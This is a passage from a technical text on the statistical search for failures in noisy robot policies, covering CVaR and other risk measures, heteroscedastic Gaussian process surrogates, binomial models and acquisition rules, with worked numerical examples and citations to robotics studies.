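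The same reversal appears in driving data. In *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications*, Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tested four neural-network steering controllers on a double left turn in CARLA, running each 1,000 times with random starting positions and steering noise. The car had to stay within 2.25 m of its path, so the margin was 2.25 m minus the largest deviation. Two did reasonably well. One had learned to imitate an expert, and the other used a control barrier function, a learned rule meant to keep the car inside a safe set of states.

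The barrier controller had the better average margin, 0.56 m against 0.43 m (midpoints of the published confidence intervals), but it met the requirement in only 86.3% of runs, against 97.5% for the imitation controller. The intervals for the two averages overlap, so the difference between them could be luck. The 11-point gap in success rate is too large for chance to explain, given 1,000 runs per controller. Lindemann and colleagues traced the barrier controller's failures to the first 10 seconds of the run, after which it always stayed within the limit.

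### Quantiles and tail averages

Two other summaries look only at the bad end of the distribution. The α-quantile is the margin that a share α of rollouts fall at or below. It is negative whenever more than a share α of rollouts fail, so searching for negative quantiles is nearly the same as searching for the region where p(x) > α. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average margin over the worst share α of rollouts:

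CVaR = q − E[max(q − M, 0)] / α, where q is the α-quantile.

For scenario A with α = 20%, the quantile is +1, because only 10% of rollouts fail. The shortfall below +1 is 4 in those rollouts and 0 in the rest, so its average is 0.4 and the CVaR is 1 − 0.4/0.2 = −1. Unlike the quantile, the CVaR reflects these failures. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) gives a similar case, in which two systems have positive quantiles but only one has a negative CVaR. The result still depends on α. At α = 50%, scenario A's CVaR is +0.2, the same as B's, and for larger α the search selects B again.

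Comparing quantiles at a single α can also miss differences that appear at another α. Lindemann and colleagues simulated a delivery robot on several routes past two areas whose positions were uncertain. On three of the routes, 90% of the runs had a margin of about 0.25 or more. The margin that 97.5% of runs met or exceeded was still about 0.25 on one of these routes, but about 0.16 on the other two.

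Papers also define α differently. *RCSP* (2026), on planning for mobile robots, uses α for the share of outcomes in the tail, so a small α is cautious. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) uses it for a confidence level, which makes a large α cautious. In its simulated arena, a wheeled robot trained at α = 0.9 collided in 1.7% of runs, compared with 12% for one trained at 0.1. A tester who copied the 0.9 but treated it as a tail share would be searching for almost the plain mean.

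CVaR also equals the mean under the worst-case change to the outcome probabilities, within a set limit (*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). With α = 20%, any outcome can become up to five times as likely. Scenario A's failures would then rise from 10% to 50% of rollouts, and its mean margin would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−3) = −1, which matches the CVaR. A tester who suspects that the simulator's failure rate is a few times too low could choose α on that basis.

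The drawback of CVaR is that it takes many rollouts to estimate. The usual estimate, which *RCSP* describes, sorts the N outcomes and averages the worst αN. With 20 rollouts and α = 10%, that leaves two. Lindemann and colleagues calculated 99% bounds on the CVaR of the worst 15% of runs, using 1,000 rollouts. For the imitation controller, the bounds on the margin were −1.44 and +2.35 m. They had clipped all margins to between −1.25 and +2.25 m, so these bounds ruled out nothing, and they dropped CVaR from the rest of the study. By their formula, bringing the pessimistic bound within 0.1 m of the estimate would take about 230,000 rollouts per controller. The formula is conservative, though, and the raw estimates did rank the two controllers as expected, at +0.09 m for imitation and −0.29 m for the barrier controller.

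If the simulator can restart from any chosen state, the tester can simulate fewer steps by concentrating on those that affect the tail. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports the same accuracy as complete rollouts with two to four times fewer simulated steps. The experiments used small problems with a finite list of states, and no such list exists for a policy that acts on camera images.

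### Pass-or-fail results and margins

CVaR is of little use without margins. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the worst 10% of rollouts average 1 − p/0.1 when p is below 10%, and 0 when p is higher. CVaR therefore ranks scenarios in the same order as p(x) below 10% and gives them all the same value above it, so in the invented population it could not distinguish a 30% failure rate from a 90% one. Bourigault and colleagues prove more generally that CVaR moves exactly with the mean when the probability of falling short of the best result is below the tail fraction α.

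Margins help most when failures are the extreme end of ordinary variation. Suppose a scenario's margin follows a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.25, so its failure probability p is 2.3%. Twenty rollouts will all pass with probability 0.63, in which case the tester knows only that p is probably below 14%. If the 20 margins have the same mean and standard deviation as the distribution, a normal model gives a 95% range for p of roughly 0.3% to 11%. The upper limit is only modestly lower, but the tester also learns, before seeing a failure, that failures are likely to exist.

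Scenario A gives no such warning. It passes ten rollouts in a row with probability 0.35, and each pass has a margin of +1, so a normal distribution fitted to those ten margins would give a failure probability of zero. Grasping often behaves this way because the fingers either hold the cup or don't. When failures occur without near misses, the margin adds almost no information beyond whether the rollout passed.

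Margins also become hard to compare when a task can fail in different ways. A robot putting away dishes might miss the shelf by 2 cm, exceed a force limit by 5 newtons or finish 3 seconds late. Dividing each margin by its tolerance removes the units, but being 10% late is still not as bad as pressing 10% too hard on someone's hand. Shahrooei and colleagues mention an approach by Ghosh and colleagues that fits a separate Gaussian process to each part of the requirement, which also lets the engineer see which part failed. The sign of the margin means the same thing in every part, so p(x) can pool different kinds of failure, but a mean or a CVaR that pools them needs a common scale.

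### Risk-sensitive optimization on a robot

Roboticists first used the spread of outcomes to choose good policies, not to find bad scenarios. Kuindersma, Grupen and Barto, in *Variable Risk Control via Stochastic Optimization* (2013), ranked policies by

mean cost + κ × standard deviation of the cost.

A positive κ penalises unpredictable policies, and a negative κ favours them. Both terms were estimated with a Gaussian process that allowed the noise to differ between policies. The next section explains this type of surrogate.

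Their robot, the 19 kg uBot-5, balances on two wheels. They hit it with a swinging 3.3 kg mass, hard enough that its wheels alone could not keep it upright, and let the optimizer choose how it threw its arms to recover. The cost was the energy used plus a fixed penalty of 5 for a fall. After 45 trials, or about two and a half minutes of experience, they picked four policies with different values of κ and ran each ten times. The policies for κ = 2 and κ = 0 recovered reliably and did not differ significantly. The policy for κ = −2 fell about half the time, and its cost had a significantly higher mean and variance, as the model had predicted. Ten runs per policy is a small test, but the model had identified an unreliable policy from trials that included no repeats designed for that purpose.

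An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Variational Bayesian Optimization for Runtime Risk-Sensitive Control* (2012), includes a simulated pendulum example that shows why the mean cost was not enough. The motor's strength varied at random between attempts. The cautious policy always swung the pendulum up in three swings, with a cost of 18.2 for a weak motor, 17.0 for an average one and 15.9 for a strong one. The risky policy tried to do it in two swings, and its costs were 19.9, 17.7 and 13.0. The unweighted averages are 17.0 for the cautious policy and 16.9 for the risky one, so the mean barely separates them even though the risky policy's cost varies more.

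For failure search, scenarios take the place of policies, and the search minimises the mean margin minus κ standard deviations. Scenario A has a standard deviation of 1.2, so it scores 0.6 − 1.2κ and ranks below B once κ exceeds one third. The criterion can also flag safe scenarios, because unusually good outcomes raise the standard deviation too. A scenario with a margin of +0.5 in 90% of rollouts and +4.5 in the rest never fails, but it has the same standard deviation as A and scores −0.3 with κ = 1, well below B. The predicted standard deviation in Kuindersma and colleagues' method also combines outcome randomness with model uncertainty, so an untried scenario can score as risky only because nobody has run it. This is useful for exploration but not for a final ranking.

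Makarova, Usmanova and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-averse Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization*, replaced the standard deviation with the variance. They run each chosen setting several times and fit one surrogate to the means and another to the variances. In a test with three settings that were equally good on average, ordinary Bayesian optimization most often chose the noisiest, while their method favoured the least noisy. Che, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization for Risk-Aware AutoRL*, let the number of repeats vary between 2 and 20 and used the method to tune reinforcement-learning algorithms. Their version ranked best overall, though not in every group of tasks.

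Che and colleagues also warn that using the variance makes the result depend on scale. With a weight of 1 on the variance, scenario A scores 0.6 − 1.44 = −0.84 and the search correctly picks it over B. If the tester records the same margins in units ten times larger, A scores 0.06 − 0.0144 = 0.046 and B scores 0.02, so the search picks B. The standard deviation avoids this problem because it has the same units as the mean. Neither paper searches for failures, so neither tests how well these criteria find them.

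### Rare severe failures and frequent mild ones

Ranking scenarios by failure probability gives a dropped sponge the same weight as a crushed finger. The simplest correction is to rank them by expected harm, p(x) × s(x), where p(x) is the probability of failure in scenario x and s(x) is the average severity of a failure there. A failure that occurs 1% of the time then outranks one that occurs 90% of the time only if it is more than 90 times as severe.

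The margin can measure the severity of a failure if its size below zero is meaningful. *Control Design for Risk-Based Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) describes risk measures as capturing both the probability and the severity of a violation. Suppose scenario D gives a margin of +1 in 60% of rollouts and −0.5 in 40%. D fails four times as often as A and has a lower mean margin, +0.4, but A's failures are six times as deep. The average depth below zero over all rollouts, with successes counted as zero, is 0.3 for A and 0.2 for D, and the CVaR at 10% is −3 for A and −0.5 for D. A search on p(x) or the mean margin therefore picks D, while a search on expected depth or CVaR picks A.

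A margin of −3 need not be six times as harmful as one of −0.5. Lindemann and colleagues allow for this by applying an increasing cost function to the negated margin before calculating the risk. The function could rise steeply at the depth where a car leaves the road, for example. They also clip the margin, so a car 3.5 m off its path counts the same as one 10 m off. This is reasonable for comparing lane keeping, but it removes the difference between a scrape and a serious crash. The fixed penalty of 5 in the uBot-5 experiment similarly made every fall equally bad, and the robot was attached to a safety line.

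Severity weights depend on where the robot works, so it is useful to store the raw measurements as well as the final score. Kuindersma and colleagues did this in a second experiment, in which the uBot-5 learned over 30 trials to lift a 1 kg bottle of detergent. To simulate the demands of a cramped workspace, they then penalized wheel movement more heavily and recalculated the cost of the old trials. The policy they selected using the recalculated costs had a significantly lower average cost under the new weights, with no new learning trials.

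Some testers believe that no number of dropped cups is as bad as an injury, so a single weighted score doesn't suit them. They can run a separate search for each class of failure, with a much lower threshold for the severe ones. This soon requires many rollouts, because five rollouts miss a failure with 1% probability 95% of the time. A large severity weight doesn't help, since it has no effect until a failure occurs. The search for severe failures therefore needs a margin that also varies among safe runs, such as the smallest distance between the gripper and a person's hand.

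## Fitting a surrogate when noise differs between scenarios

The Gaussian process in the first section applies one noise variance, σ², to every scenario. Suppose scenario E gives a safety margin of 0.2 on every rollout, while scenario F gives +1.2 half the time and −0.8 the other half. Both have a mean margin of 0.2, but E never fails and F fails half the time. A tester runs each scenario four times, and F fails in two of its four rollouts. The noise variance is 0 in E and 1 in F, so a single value fitted to all eight rollouts is about 0.5.

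With a prior mean of 0, a prior variance of 1 and no similarity between E and F, the surrogate predicts a mean margin of 0.18 with a variance of 0.11 for both. The predicted failure probability is the chance that the next margin falls below zero:

p(x) = Φ(−m(x) / √(v(x) + σ²))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The formula gives 41% for both scenarios. With the correct noise variance for each, it gives 0% for E and 44% for F.

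### What a single noise level does to a failure search

The same thing happens with pass-or-fail data. In the invented population, the average noise variance is 0.0207, so a surrogate with one noise level gives the average of five rollouts a standard error of 6.4 percentage points in every scenario. The true standard error is 4.4 points in a scenario that fails 1% of the time and 20.5 points in one that fails 30% of the time. The surrogate's error bars are therefore about three times too narrow in the high-failure scenarios the search is meant to find.

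Binois, Huang and colleagues (2019) note in *Replication or exploration?* that the variance of a Gaussian process depends on where the rollouts were run and on the assumed noise, but not on the outcomes. Unless the tester refits σ² or the kernel, four passes leave a scenario with the same uncertainty as two passes and two failures.

Some recent robot-testing papers, including Shahrooei and colleagues (2024), still use this default, and others don't state their noise model. In *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations*, Parashar, Garg and colleagues (2024) fit a Gaussian process to simulated failures and 20 trials on a real robot arm, in which a diffusion policy pushed a T-shaped block to a target, but they don't specify the noise that the Gaussian process assumes. They chose each new starting position far from the earlier ones, so the trials contain no repeats from which to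 measure the noise.

Their surrogate correctly predicted 89% of the failures among 20 random test positions, compared with 11% for one fitted to simulations alone. It was slightly worse on the successes, at 82% compared with 91%. Most of the extra failures came from the arm's limited reach, which the simulator ignored. A block that the arm cannot reach fails on every rollout, so the test gives little evidence about intermittent failures. A follow-up, *Cost-aware Discovery of Contextual Failures using Bayesian Active Learning* (Parashar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), builds its surrogate from an expert's feedback instead of a fixed cost formula. This could add another source of noise, because an expert may judge two similar rollouts differently.

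A surrogate that removes the noise can also estimate the wrong failure rate. *Reliability analysis for data-driven noisy models using active learning* (Pires, Moustapha and colleagues, 2024) fits a Gaussian process with constant noise and counts a scenario as failing if its predicted mean margin is below zero. Suppose the true margin varies between scenarios with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and each run adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. Without the noise, 0.13% of runs would fail, and with it 1.7% fail. The paper treats the 1.7% as an error, which makes sense when the noise is an artefact of the computation. A robot policy's own randomness remains after deployment, so 1.7% is the right figure here. *Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models* (2020) draws a similar contrast between spatial statistics, where measurement error is mostly a nuisance, and random simulators, where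 the variability can itself be of interest.

### Stochastic kriging and the zero-variance trap

Kriging is another name for Gaussian process prediction, from its use in mapping ore deposits. Ankenman, Nelson and Staum introduced stochastic kriging in 2010 for simulators whose noise varies with the inputs. The tester runs each of n scenarios several times, with aᵢ rollouts in scenario i, and computes the average margin ȳᵢ and the sample variance

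sᵢ² = Σ (y − ȳᵢ)² / (aᵢ − 1).

The average margin for scenario i has variance sᵢ²/aᵢ. Stochastic kriging puts these variances in a diagonal matrix S. It uses the same Gaussian process formulas for the mean and variance, but replaces σ²I with S and the individual margins y with the per-scenario averages ȳ.

For E, the sample variance is 0, so the predicted mean is 0.2 with no uncertainty. For F, it is 1.33, so the average of four rollouts has a variance of 0.33, and the surrogate predicts a mean of 0.15 with a variance of 0.25. The predictions for the two scenarios now differ. To predict the noise in an untried scenario, the method fits a second Gaussian process to the sample variances.

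The weakness of using sample variances is that they are noisy. With normal noise, the relative standard error of sᵢ² from aᵢ rollouts is √(2/(aᵢ − 1)), which is 71% for five rollouts and 47% for ten. Ankenman and colleagues recommend at least ten rollouts per scenario. A scenario with one rollout is unusable because it has no sample variance.

Binois, Gramacy and Ludkovski (2016), in *Practical heteroskedastic Gaussian process modeling for large simulation experiments*, tested stochastic kriging on a simulated epidemic. The standard deviation of the number of new infections ranged from 0 to 86, depending on how many people were infected or susceptible at the start. They ran 1,000 starting conditions, half only five times and the rest 10 to 100 times. Stochastic kriging's predicted means were inaccurate even at starting conditions with 50 or 100 runs, and a noise map fitted directly to the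 sample variances was much less accurate than one from their own joint model, described below.

Pass-or-fail data create a worse problem, because identical outcomes have zero sample variance. A scenario with a 30% failure probability passes four rollouts out of four with probability 0.7⁴ = 0.24. Stochastic kriging then treats the observed failure rate of 0% as exact and predicts 0% for that scenario with no uncertainty, even if every neighbouring scenario failed. An acquisition rule that favours uncertain scenarios will not return to it, although four passes show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is below 53%.

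If a tester ran every scenario in the invented population four times, about 12 of the 50 scenarios that fail 30% of the time would pass every rollout and be missed in this way. Scenarios with observed failures would get too little weight. One failure in four rollouts gives a sample variance of 0.25, so the observed rate has a variance of 0.0625, while the variance between the scenarios' true rates is only 0.0116. If the surrogate used the population average as its prior mean and ignored neighbours, it would predict a failure probability of 6.7% for such a scenario, but the true average for these scenarios is 11.5%. The surrogate would be too certain about passes and too doubtful about failures, and both errors make the policy look safer than it is.

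With the recommended ten rollouts, only one or two of the 50 scenarios with a 30% failure probability would pass every time. But about 86% of all scenarios would still show zero variance, and most of those would have a failure probability of 1%. A simple fix is to compute each variance from (k + 1)/(a + 2) instead of the observed rate k/a, where k is the number of failures in a rollouts. After four passes and no failures, this gives a rate of 1/6, and a variance of 0.139 for a single rollout or 0.035 for the average of the four.

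### Learning the noise as a second process

Goldberg, Williams and Bishop proposed in 1998 to model the noise together with the mean. One Gaussian process describes the average margin and another describes the logarithm of the noise variance, which guarantees that the variance is positive. Repeated rollouts of the same scenario are unnecessary, because rollouts in similar scenarios show how much the margin varies.

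Goldberg and colleagues' method is slow. Fitting a Gaussian process to N rollouts requires decomposing an N × N matrix, which takes about N³ operations. Their method samples many possible sets of noise levels and updates the N levels in each set one at a time, so each sample takes about N⁴ operations, or 62.5 billion for 500 rollouts. In 2007, Kersting and colleagues replaced the sampling with a search for the most likely noise levels, which is much faster, but the resulting levels can jump between similar scenarios.

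Binois, Gramacy and Ludkovski's method, released as the software package hetGP, reduces the computation further by averaging repeated rollouts. If a scenario has *a* rollouts, each with noise variance *r*, their average is equivalent to a single observation with noise variance *r*/*a*. The tester can therefore replace *N* rollouts with *n* averages, where *n* is the number of distinct scenarios, and get identical predictions for the mean margin. The computation then scales with *n*³ instead of *N*³. For 100 scenarios with 25 rollouts each, that is a reduction by a factor of 15,625. Binois and colleagues measured a speed-up of more than 4,000 times in a timing test of about this size.

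The model finds the noise levels by maximising one function:

log L = −(N/2) log ν − ½ Σ [(aᵢ − 1) log λᵢ + log aᵢ] − ½ log |C + Λ/A| − (n/2) log ν_g − ½ log |C_g + g/A| + constant

ν = (1/N) [Σ aᵢ tᵢ²/λᵢ + ȳᵀ (C + Λ/A)⁻¹ ȳ]

Here ν is the overall scale of the margins, C is the correlation matrix between scenarios, and νλᵢ is the noise variance in scenario i. The diagonal matrix Λ/A has entries λᵢ/aᵢ, and tᵢ² is the variance of the repeats in scenario i, computed with divisor aᵢ instead of aᵢ − 1. Symbols with subscript g have the same meanings for the log-noise, and g itself controls how strongly the model smooths it.

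If λᵢ is too small for the observed spread, the term aᵢtᵢ²/λᵢ grows and ν rises, which lowers the likelihood. If λᵢ is too large, the term (aᵢ − 1) log λᵢ lowers the likelihood. The two terms with subscript g penalise log-noise values that differ sharply between similar scenarios. A scenario with one rollout provides no direct measurement of spread, because tᵢ² and aᵢ − 1 are both 0, but its outcome still enters through ȳ. If that outcome is far from what similar scenarios suggest, the estimated noise for that scenario rises.

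Smoothing the noise variance across similar scenarios keeps the surrogate from treating a run of identical outcomes as noise-free, provided the neighbours' outcomes vary. Suppose the surrogate uses similar scenarios to predict a failure rate of 30%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and to estimate the noise variance at 0.21. The scenario then passes four times. The average of four rollouts has a noise variance of 0.0525, so the prediction drops from 30% to 25%, with a standard deviation of about 9 points. Stochastic kriging would use the scenario's own sample variance, which is zero, and predict exactly 0%. If the neighbours also passed every time, the smoothed variance would be close to zero too, and the problem would return.

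The package also guards against fitting noise differences that don't exist. It starts from a model with a single noise level and keeps that model if allowing the noise to vary does not explain the data better. Testers can also force the noise to change more slowly between scenarios than the mean does, which leaves fewer parameters to estimate.

Binois and colleagues compared models with constant and varying noise on 133 measurements from simulated motorcycle crashes, where the spread changes strongly with time since impact. Over 300 random splits into training and test data, the two models had the same average squared error, but the one with varying noise had a better log score (4.26 against 4.59, where lower is better). That model gave the actual outcomes about 1.4 times as much probability density on average. This matters for a failure search, which needs the spread as well as the mean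 to calculate p(x).

A larger test used a simulated company that builds five products from eight parts. Each of 2,000 stock plans was run ten times, and the models were trained on half the plans, using one to ten runs of each. The varying-noise model predicted clearly better than the one-noise models, both for unseen plans and for held-back runs of the training plans. On the held-back runs, it also beat the average and variance of each plan's own repeats, so smoothing helps even in scenarios with direct measurements.

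These methods assume that noise varies smoothly with the scenario parameters. Murph, Strait and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis in the Presence of Intrinsic Stochasticity for Discrete Fracture Network Simulations*, used hetGP on a simulator of gas moving through cracked rock. They varied five inputs over 487 initial runs, then added 250 runs chosen by an algorithm. The noise level clearly varied, but they found too little evidence that it depended on the inputs. In a robot test, this could happen if the noise depends on something the tester left out of x, such as which way the cup's handle faces. Smoothing then assigns an average noise level to scenarios that have little in common.

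### Models for pass-or-fail outcomes

Pass-or-fail outcomes don't need a separate noise model, because the variance p(1 − p) follows from the failure probability. Gaussian process classification uses this relationship. It models a hidden score h(x) as a Gaussian process and converts it to a probability with p(x) = Φ(h(x)), so predictions always lie between 0 and 1, whereas a Gaussian process fitted directly to zeros and ones can predict a negative failure rate.

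If scenario x fails k times in a rollouts, the probability of that result is proportional to

p(x)ᵏ (1 − p(x))ᵃ⁻ᵏ.

The binomial likelihood of four passes is 1 if the failure rate p is 0, 0.24 if p = 30%, 0.06 if p = 50% and 0.0001 if p = 90%. Four passes nearly rule out a 90% failure rate, but a 30% rate remains about a quarter as plausible as 0%. Fitting with this likelihood doesn't require a variance estimate, so it avoids treating the zero sample variance of four passes as certainty.

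For a single scenario, a Beta distribution with parameters 6 and 14 has the same prior mean and standard deviation as before, a failure rate of 30% and 10 points. Each failure adds 1 to the first parameter and each pass adds 1 to the second. After four passes the parameters are 6 and 18, so the expected failure rate is 6/24 = 25%, with a standard deviation of 8.7 points. This is almost the same answer as smoothing gave, but the binomial version doesn't need a noise variance estimated from the neighbours.

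A Gaussian process classifier gets its expectation from neighbouring scenarios and has no exact formula for the result. Software approximates it, usually by repeatedly solving an n × n system until the estimates settle. The counts k and a contain all the information in the repeats, so the cost again depends on the number of distinct scenarios. Tesch, Schneider and Choset (2013), in *Expensive Function Optimization with Stochastic Binary Outcomes*, adapted this kind of model to robot experiments that only succeed or fail. They used it to teach a real snake robot to move over an obstacle. Their goal was to find good controllers, but the surrogate works the same way when scenarios replace controllers. (Their rule for picking the next experiment belongs to the next section.)

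Software often sets the prior mean of the hidden score to 0, which predicts a 50% failure probability in every unexplored scenario. For a policy that usually succeeds, the search would then spend rollouts in untested regions looking for failures that mostly aren't there. If the score has prior mean m and standard deviation τ, the average predicted failure probability is Φ(m/√(1 + τ²)). With τ = 1, setting m to −2.6 gives about 3.3%, close to the average in the invented population. The pilot study estimates that average.

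The binomial likelihood also assumes that repeats are independent. If the tester reuses one seed and it controls all the randomness, four passes are one pass counted four times, and the surrogate's uncertainty estimates become too small. A gripper that wears out during a day of testing has a similar effect. The model is also weak when failures are scarce. In the invented population, 100 random rollouts contain only three or four failures, too few to learn how failure depends on several parameters, so the kernel and the prior mean largely determine the predictions.

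### Modelling the whole distribution of outcomes

The noise in a margin can be non-normal. Scenario A from the previous section fails in 10% of rollouts, but a Gaussian process that had learned the scenario's mean margin (0.6) and standard deviation (1.2) perfectly would predict a failure probability of Φ(−0.5) = 31%.

A mixture density network, which Bishop proposed in 1994, is a neural network that takes x as input and outputs the weights wⱼ, means μⱼ and standard deviations σⱼ of several normal distributions. The failure probability is

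p(x) = Σ wⱼ Φ(−μⱼ/σⱼ).

For scenario A, a component near +1 with weight 0.9 and another near −3 with weight 0.1 give a 10% failure probability. Training maximizes the likelihood of the observed margins, which reintroduces the zero-variance trap. If each scenario has only one rollout, the network can increase the likelihood without limit by narrowing a component around a single observed margin. A lower limit on σⱼ prevents this.

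One network gives no measure of how uncertain its predictions are, so testers often train several from different random starting weights. Suppose three networks predict failure probabilities of 10%, 30% and 50% for a scenario. Their average is 30%, and the total variance of one outcome is 0.21. This is the sum of the average of p(1 − p), 0.183, which represents outcome randomness, and the variance between the networks, 0.027, which represents model uncertainty. Three networks that all predicted 30% would give the same total with no model uncertainty. But far from the data, agreement between networks is weak evidence that their predictions are right, because networks trained on the same rollouts can all make the same mistake.

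Stochastic emulators are surrogates that reproduce a simulator's random output. Pires, Moustapha and colleagues (2026), in *AL-SPCE*, use a version called stochastic polynomial chaos expansion. It adds an artificial random input U, drawn from a standard normal distribution, to the scenario parameters:

margin = h(x, U) + ε

Here h is a polynomial, U stands for all the randomness in the simulator, and ε is normal noise with a small standard deviation σ_ε. For example, if h = 0.5 + xU and σ_ε = 0.1, where x is one scenario parameter, the margin at x = 0 is always near 0.5 and failures almost never occur. The failure probability rises to 16% at x = 0.5 and 31% at x = 1 because the term xU makes the noise grow with x. Higher powers of U produce skewed or two-peaked distributions.

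The tester fits the polynomial's coefficients by maximum likelihood, and no scenario needs a repeat. The failure probability is then a weighted sum over fixed values uⱼ of the artificial input, with weights wⱼ:

p(x) = Σ wⱼ Φ(−h(x, uⱼ)/σ_ε)

Pires and colleagues found that using 100 values of uⱼ made the numerical error negligible. This paper treats the noise as part of the failure probability, whereas their 2024 paper removed it.

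Their first test compares a random strength with a random load and has a known failure rate of 0.315%. They fitted the emulator to 1,000 runs spread evenly over the inputs and repeated the experiment 15 times. The median estimate was 0.302%, and the estimates varied by 26% of their average, compared with 61% when they just counted failures in 1,000 runs. In a simulated epidemic with a true rate of 0.075%, the emulator estimated 0.146% from 2,000 evenly spread runs, about double the true rate. Choosing the runs adaptively gave 0.069%, which is 8% too low. They suspect that small regions with unusual noise distort the fit, which is likely to be a problem for robot policies too.

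The number of polynomial terms also grows quickly with the number of scenario parameters. A degree-3 polynomial in U and two scenario parameters has 20 possible terms, while one in U and ten scenario parameters has 364. Pires and colleagues discard most of the high-order terms, and their three test problems have one, two and four inputs.

### Checking calibration on held-out repeats

A surrogate is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. If it predicts a 30% failure rate for a group of scenarios, about 30% of their rollouts should fail. To check this, the tester holds out some scenarios entirely, runs each one several times, and compares the results with predictions from a surrogate fitted to the others. If each scenario's repeats are instead split between fitting and checking, the check only shows whether the surrogate can describe scenarios it already has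 data on.

The check must also allow for noise in the held-out averages. If the prediction has variance v(x) and a single rollout has noise variance r(x), the difference between the prediction and the held-out average should have variance v(x) + r(x)/a, where a is the number of rollouts averaged. Suppose v is 0.01 and r is 0.21 at a predicted failure rate of 30%. With ten held-out rollouts, the variance of the difference is 0.031. A tester who used only v would find that the 95% intervals contained about 73% of the held-out averages, and would wrongly reject a perfectly calibrated surrogate.

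For margins, dividing each difference between the observed and predicted values by its predicted standard deviation gives values whose variance should be about 1. With 40 held-out scenarios, a variance between about 0.55 and 1.45 is consistent with the predictions. For pass-or-fail data, the tester can group the scenarios by predicted failure rate. If eight scenarios each have a predicted rate of 30% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the tester runs each ten times, the expected number of failures is 24. If the errors in different scenarios are independent, the standard deviation of that total is 4.9, so anywhere from 14 to 34 failures would be consistent with the predictions, and a check this small can detect only large errors.

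A scoring rule combines accuracy and stated uncertainty in one number. For pass-or-fail outcomes, the log score of a rollout is log p(x) if it fails and log(1 − p(x)) if it passes, and higher is better. If a scenario passes four times and then fails, a surrogate that predicted a 0% chance of failure scores minus infinity on that failure, while one that predicted 25% scores −1.4. For a margin y, the score is −(y − m)²/V − log V, where V = v + r is the predicted variance of one rollout. Binois and colleagues used a score of this kind in the stock-plan test.

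Huang and Wong (2025), in *Fully Bayesian Sequential Design for Heteroscedastic Stochastic Simulations*, tested whether models' intervals contained the true mean, using invented functions whose means were known. They compared hetGP with a model that averages over 500 plausible sets of kernel settings and noise levels, and with a version of that model that assumes the same noise level everywhere. In a two-parameter example with strongly varying noise, hetGP's final estimates of the mean were the most accurate. But its 95% intervals contained the true mean too rarely throughout, probably because it relies on single best estimates of the settings. The intervals from both averaging models eventually contained the true mean about 95% of the time.

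The good result for the one-noise version may be misleading because Huang and Wong averaged coverage over 441 grid points, so intervals that are too wide in quiet scenarios can hide ones that are too narrow in noisy scenarios. A failure search should therefore report calibration separately for scenarios with low and intermediate predicted failure rates. A random sample of 40 scenarios from the invented population contains, on average, only two with a 30% failure rate, so the tester has to add more from the region where the surrogate predicts them. Averaging over 500 sets also means repeating the matrix calculation for each one. That is acceptable for Huang and Wong's earthquake simulations, where each run takes more than 30 hours of computing time, but in a fast robot simulator it may take longer than the rollouts themselves.

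### Choosing a surrogate

The choice of surrogate depends most on the kind of outcome. The rollout counts and parameter limits below are rough starting points, based partly on the problems above, and nobody has established them for robot policies. Huang and Wong also follow a common rule of thumb of at least ten initial scenarios per parameter. For margins with normal noise and thousands of distinct scenarios, the n³ computation becomes a limit again. Newer work such as *Scalable Heteroskedastic Gaussian Process Models for Large Inhomogeneous Datasets* (2026) addresses this.

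| Outcome | Rollouts available | Scenario parameters | Surrogate | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Dozens to thousands | Up to about 10 | Gaussian process with binomial likelihood | Too few failures, repeats that share a seed |
| Margin, similar noise in all pilot scenarios | Dozens to hundreds | Up to about 10 | Gaussian process with one noise level | Noisier scenarios that the pilot missed |
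| Margin, ten or more repeats per scenario | Hundreds to thousands | Up to about 10 | Stochastic kriging | Sample variances of zero |
| Margin, few or uneven repeats | Hundreds to thousands | Up to about 10 | hetGP | Noise that doesn't follow the parameters, intervals that are too narrow |
| Margin, skewed or two-peaked | Hundreds to thousands | Up to about 4 | Stochastic polynomial chaos expansion | Small regions with unusual noise |
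| Margin, skewed or two-peaked | Many thousands | Dozens, or images | Several mixture density networks | Components that are too narrow, shared mistakes far from the data |
| Pass or fail | Many thousands | Dozens, or images | Several neural classifiers | Shared mistakes far from the data |

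## Choosing the next scenario from noisy results

Most acquisition rules were designed for problems where repeating an experiment gives the same result. Some stop working when the result is a noisy pass or fail. With all the rules below, the tester runs the scenario with the highest score.

### How two standard rules fail

Expected improvement scores a scenario by how far its result should exceed the best result so far, counting anything below the best as zero:

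EI(x) = E[max(y(x) − y_best, 0)]

With pass-or-fail data, y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. After the first failure, y_best is 1 and no later result can exceed it, so every scenario scores zero and the software has to choose the next one by breaking ties. *Improving Robot Locomotion Through Learning Methods for Expensive Black-Box Systems* (Tesch, 2014) describes the same problem in a search for robot motions that succeed.

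When rollouts return margins, a single unlucky rollout can distort expected improvement. An untried scenario with a predicted margin of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 has an expected improvement of 0.40 if the lowest margin so far is 0. If one rollout has given a margin of −3, the expected improvement drops to 0.0004. The ranking of scenarios then depends mostly on the standard deviation of the predicted margin and very little on its mean.

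Another simple rule runs the scenario whose next outcome is hardest to predict, meaning the one with the largest total variance. Suppose scenario G has failed 500 of 1,000 rollouts, and scenario J is untried, with a uniform prior on its failure probability. Both have an expected failure probability of 0.5, so both outcomes have a variance of 0.25. If the tester runs J once and it fails, its expected failure probability rises to 2/3 and its outcome variance falls to 0.22. G's variance is still 0.25, so the rule selects G from then on.

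The model uncertainty is the variance of the failure probability itself. It distinguishes the two scenarios, since it is about 0.00025 for G and 1/12, or 0.083, for J before its first rollout. Most repairs to the standard rules score this part of the uncertainty and leave out the coin-flip part. Without a repair, a search that had learned the whole invented population would use all its rollouts on the scenarios that fail 30% of the time and none on those that fail 90% of the time, because the latter's outcomes are easier to predict.

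### Improvement in the failure probability

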